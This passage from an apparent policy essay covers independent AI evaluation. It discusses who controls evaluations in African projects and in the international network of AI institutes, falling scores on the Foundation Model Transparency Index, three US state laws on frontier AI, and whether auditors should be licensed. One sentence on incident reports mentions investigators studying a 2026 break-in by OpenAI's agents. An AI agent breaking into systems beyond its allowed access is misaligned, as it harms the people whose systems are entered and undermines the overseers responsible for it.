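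For the first set, they searched for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They coded four points: who had power over the project, on what terms it had access to resources, whether the evaluation was adequate for its purpose, and how independent the African participants were. They divided power into *design authority* (deciding what to test and how to score it) and *infrastructure authority* (controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models).

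| Who had authority | Projects | Example | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and some or all of the design | 4 | Hospitals in five countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study run from Barcelona | None or minimal, where assessed |
| An African-led team controlled the design but not the resources | 5 | AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and relied on credits from two providers | Partial at most |
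| An African-led team controlled the design and at least some of the resources | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition with a foundation's grant | Partial or high |

Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The results also depend on how they coded resources. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a technology company do not, because the company could withdraw them. This is reasonable for a single project, but Sunbird's independence would look less secure if it were judged on whether it could test next year's models.

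The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so money was not always the obstacle. Its ten African co-authors, who were clinicians and researchers, received credit for collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis.

Adan and colleagues examined the joint tests, whose participants are mostly rich countries, to find out whether the pattern simply reflects poverty. The network that runs the tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has published three exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not join the third, which left 29 records of an institute's role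 to code.

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, it annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it also built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are risks of local concern. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya did not run models. National income doesn't fully explain which institutes ran models, because Canada also has no documented runs in any exercise.

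The division of work may have affected the results. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili more easily than anyone else in the network, but they did not control the scoring tool. The records are not enough to establish that this arrangement caused the errors.

The study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants'. The documents also don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Still, the finding weakens any claim to independence based on a list of participants, because an institute can be credited as co-author of an evaluation it cannot repeat. Adan and colleagues want participants to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of each exercise and be free to publish separately.

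### A falling transparency score

If outsiders cannot test a model, they depend on what its developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured this disclosure since 2023. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use.

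| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 (IBM) |

xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score in 2025, at 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all came in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

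The fall of 17 points overstates how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers changed the indicators. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that several of them were made stricter. The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, but these additions don't explain the whole fall. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which had all taken part in 2024, lost an average of 15.5 points each, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some companies clearly disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

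Companies usually publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. None of them adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

The index itself counts disclosures without checking whether they are true. A company earns a point for naming the outside organisations that tested its model before release, whatever access they had and whatever they found. Effort plays a part as well, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and another member reviewed his contributions, but this is the sort of move that Bak-Coleman complains about.)

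### Three state laws

Several US states require the largest developers to make some of these disclosures. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

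| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Once it is public, anyone can check whether it contains what the law requires and whether the developer quietly weakens it later. Outsiders can also compare it with what the developer publishes about each new model. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks, then reports no such test for a new model, a journalist can ask why. But the journalist has no way to verify a developer's report that the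 model passed.

California partly compensates for this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone still has to discover that a statement is false. That person is most likely to be an employee, so the law's protection of whistleblowers is its most useful provision for verification. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

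Incident reports go to the state first. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives them and publishes only anonymised summaries. New York's shorter reporting deadline helps officials respond, but it doesn't let researchers examine what happened. The investigators who studied the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 had transcripts and six days inside the company, access that an incident report could not have replaced.

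The Illinois law is the first of the three to require a yearly audit by someone outside both the company and the government. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the test for help with cyberattacks took place and whether the result matches the public report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

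How much the public learns in 2028 will depend on the auditor's access and criteria, and on how much of each report is published. In Europe, many auditors of online platforms judged companies by the companies' own benchmarks. Audits of frontier developers could have the same problem, because each developer writes its own framework.

### Should auditors need a licence?

When audits are compulsory, it matters who counts as an auditor. By September 2026, state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans contained enough competing ideas that the Center for Democracy and Technology published a guide to them, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

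One approach to outside evaluation is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government designates and supervises to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers whom such bodies should serve, what access they need and how to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit and fund evaluators. The federation argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by AI companies or by assessors they choose. That fairly describes most private evaluations, but "entirely" goes too far because government institutes also test models.

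The case for licensing AI auditors comes largely from finance. Casper and colleagues describe how companies that choose and pay their auditors can shop for a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to compete by demanding less. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards. A similar board for AI could require developers to give auditors a minimum level of access, bar auditors with financial ties to developers, and withdraw the licence of anyone who signed a careless report. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove the incentive to please a client.

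The same paper raises the objection that large companies can influence the criteria, the methods and the choice of auditors until the licence protects the industry from its critics. A few well-connected firms might qualify while more sceptical evaluators do not. Adan and colleagues have a related worry about standards such as AEF-1. The drafters are mostly organisations that already have the infrastructure to meet these standards, so a licence based on them could shut out evaluators in poorer countries.

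Licensing also depends on the profession knowing what good work looks like. Financial auditors apply detailed rules that accountants have developed over decades, but evaluators of language models still disagree about basic methods. A licence could show that a firm had no conflicts of interest and kept secrets safely, but not yet that its tests would find a dangerous ability. In July 2026 the international network published guidance for third-party evaluators, but it presents this as best practice and does not license evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026).

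The most serious objection is that companies could gain legal protection by passing an assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some lawsuits. Under such a rule, victims would bear the losses from a licensed auditor's mistake.

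Auditors should need a licence to sign a compulsory audit, but researchers should not need one to test a model. ProPublica's reporters probably would not have qualified as auditors in 2016, but they needed nobody's approval to compare COMPAS scores with court records. For a closed model, unlicensed researchers would need an equivalent right to send queries and publish the results without losing their accounts or being sued. Licensed auditors would examine the weights, the data and the internal records.
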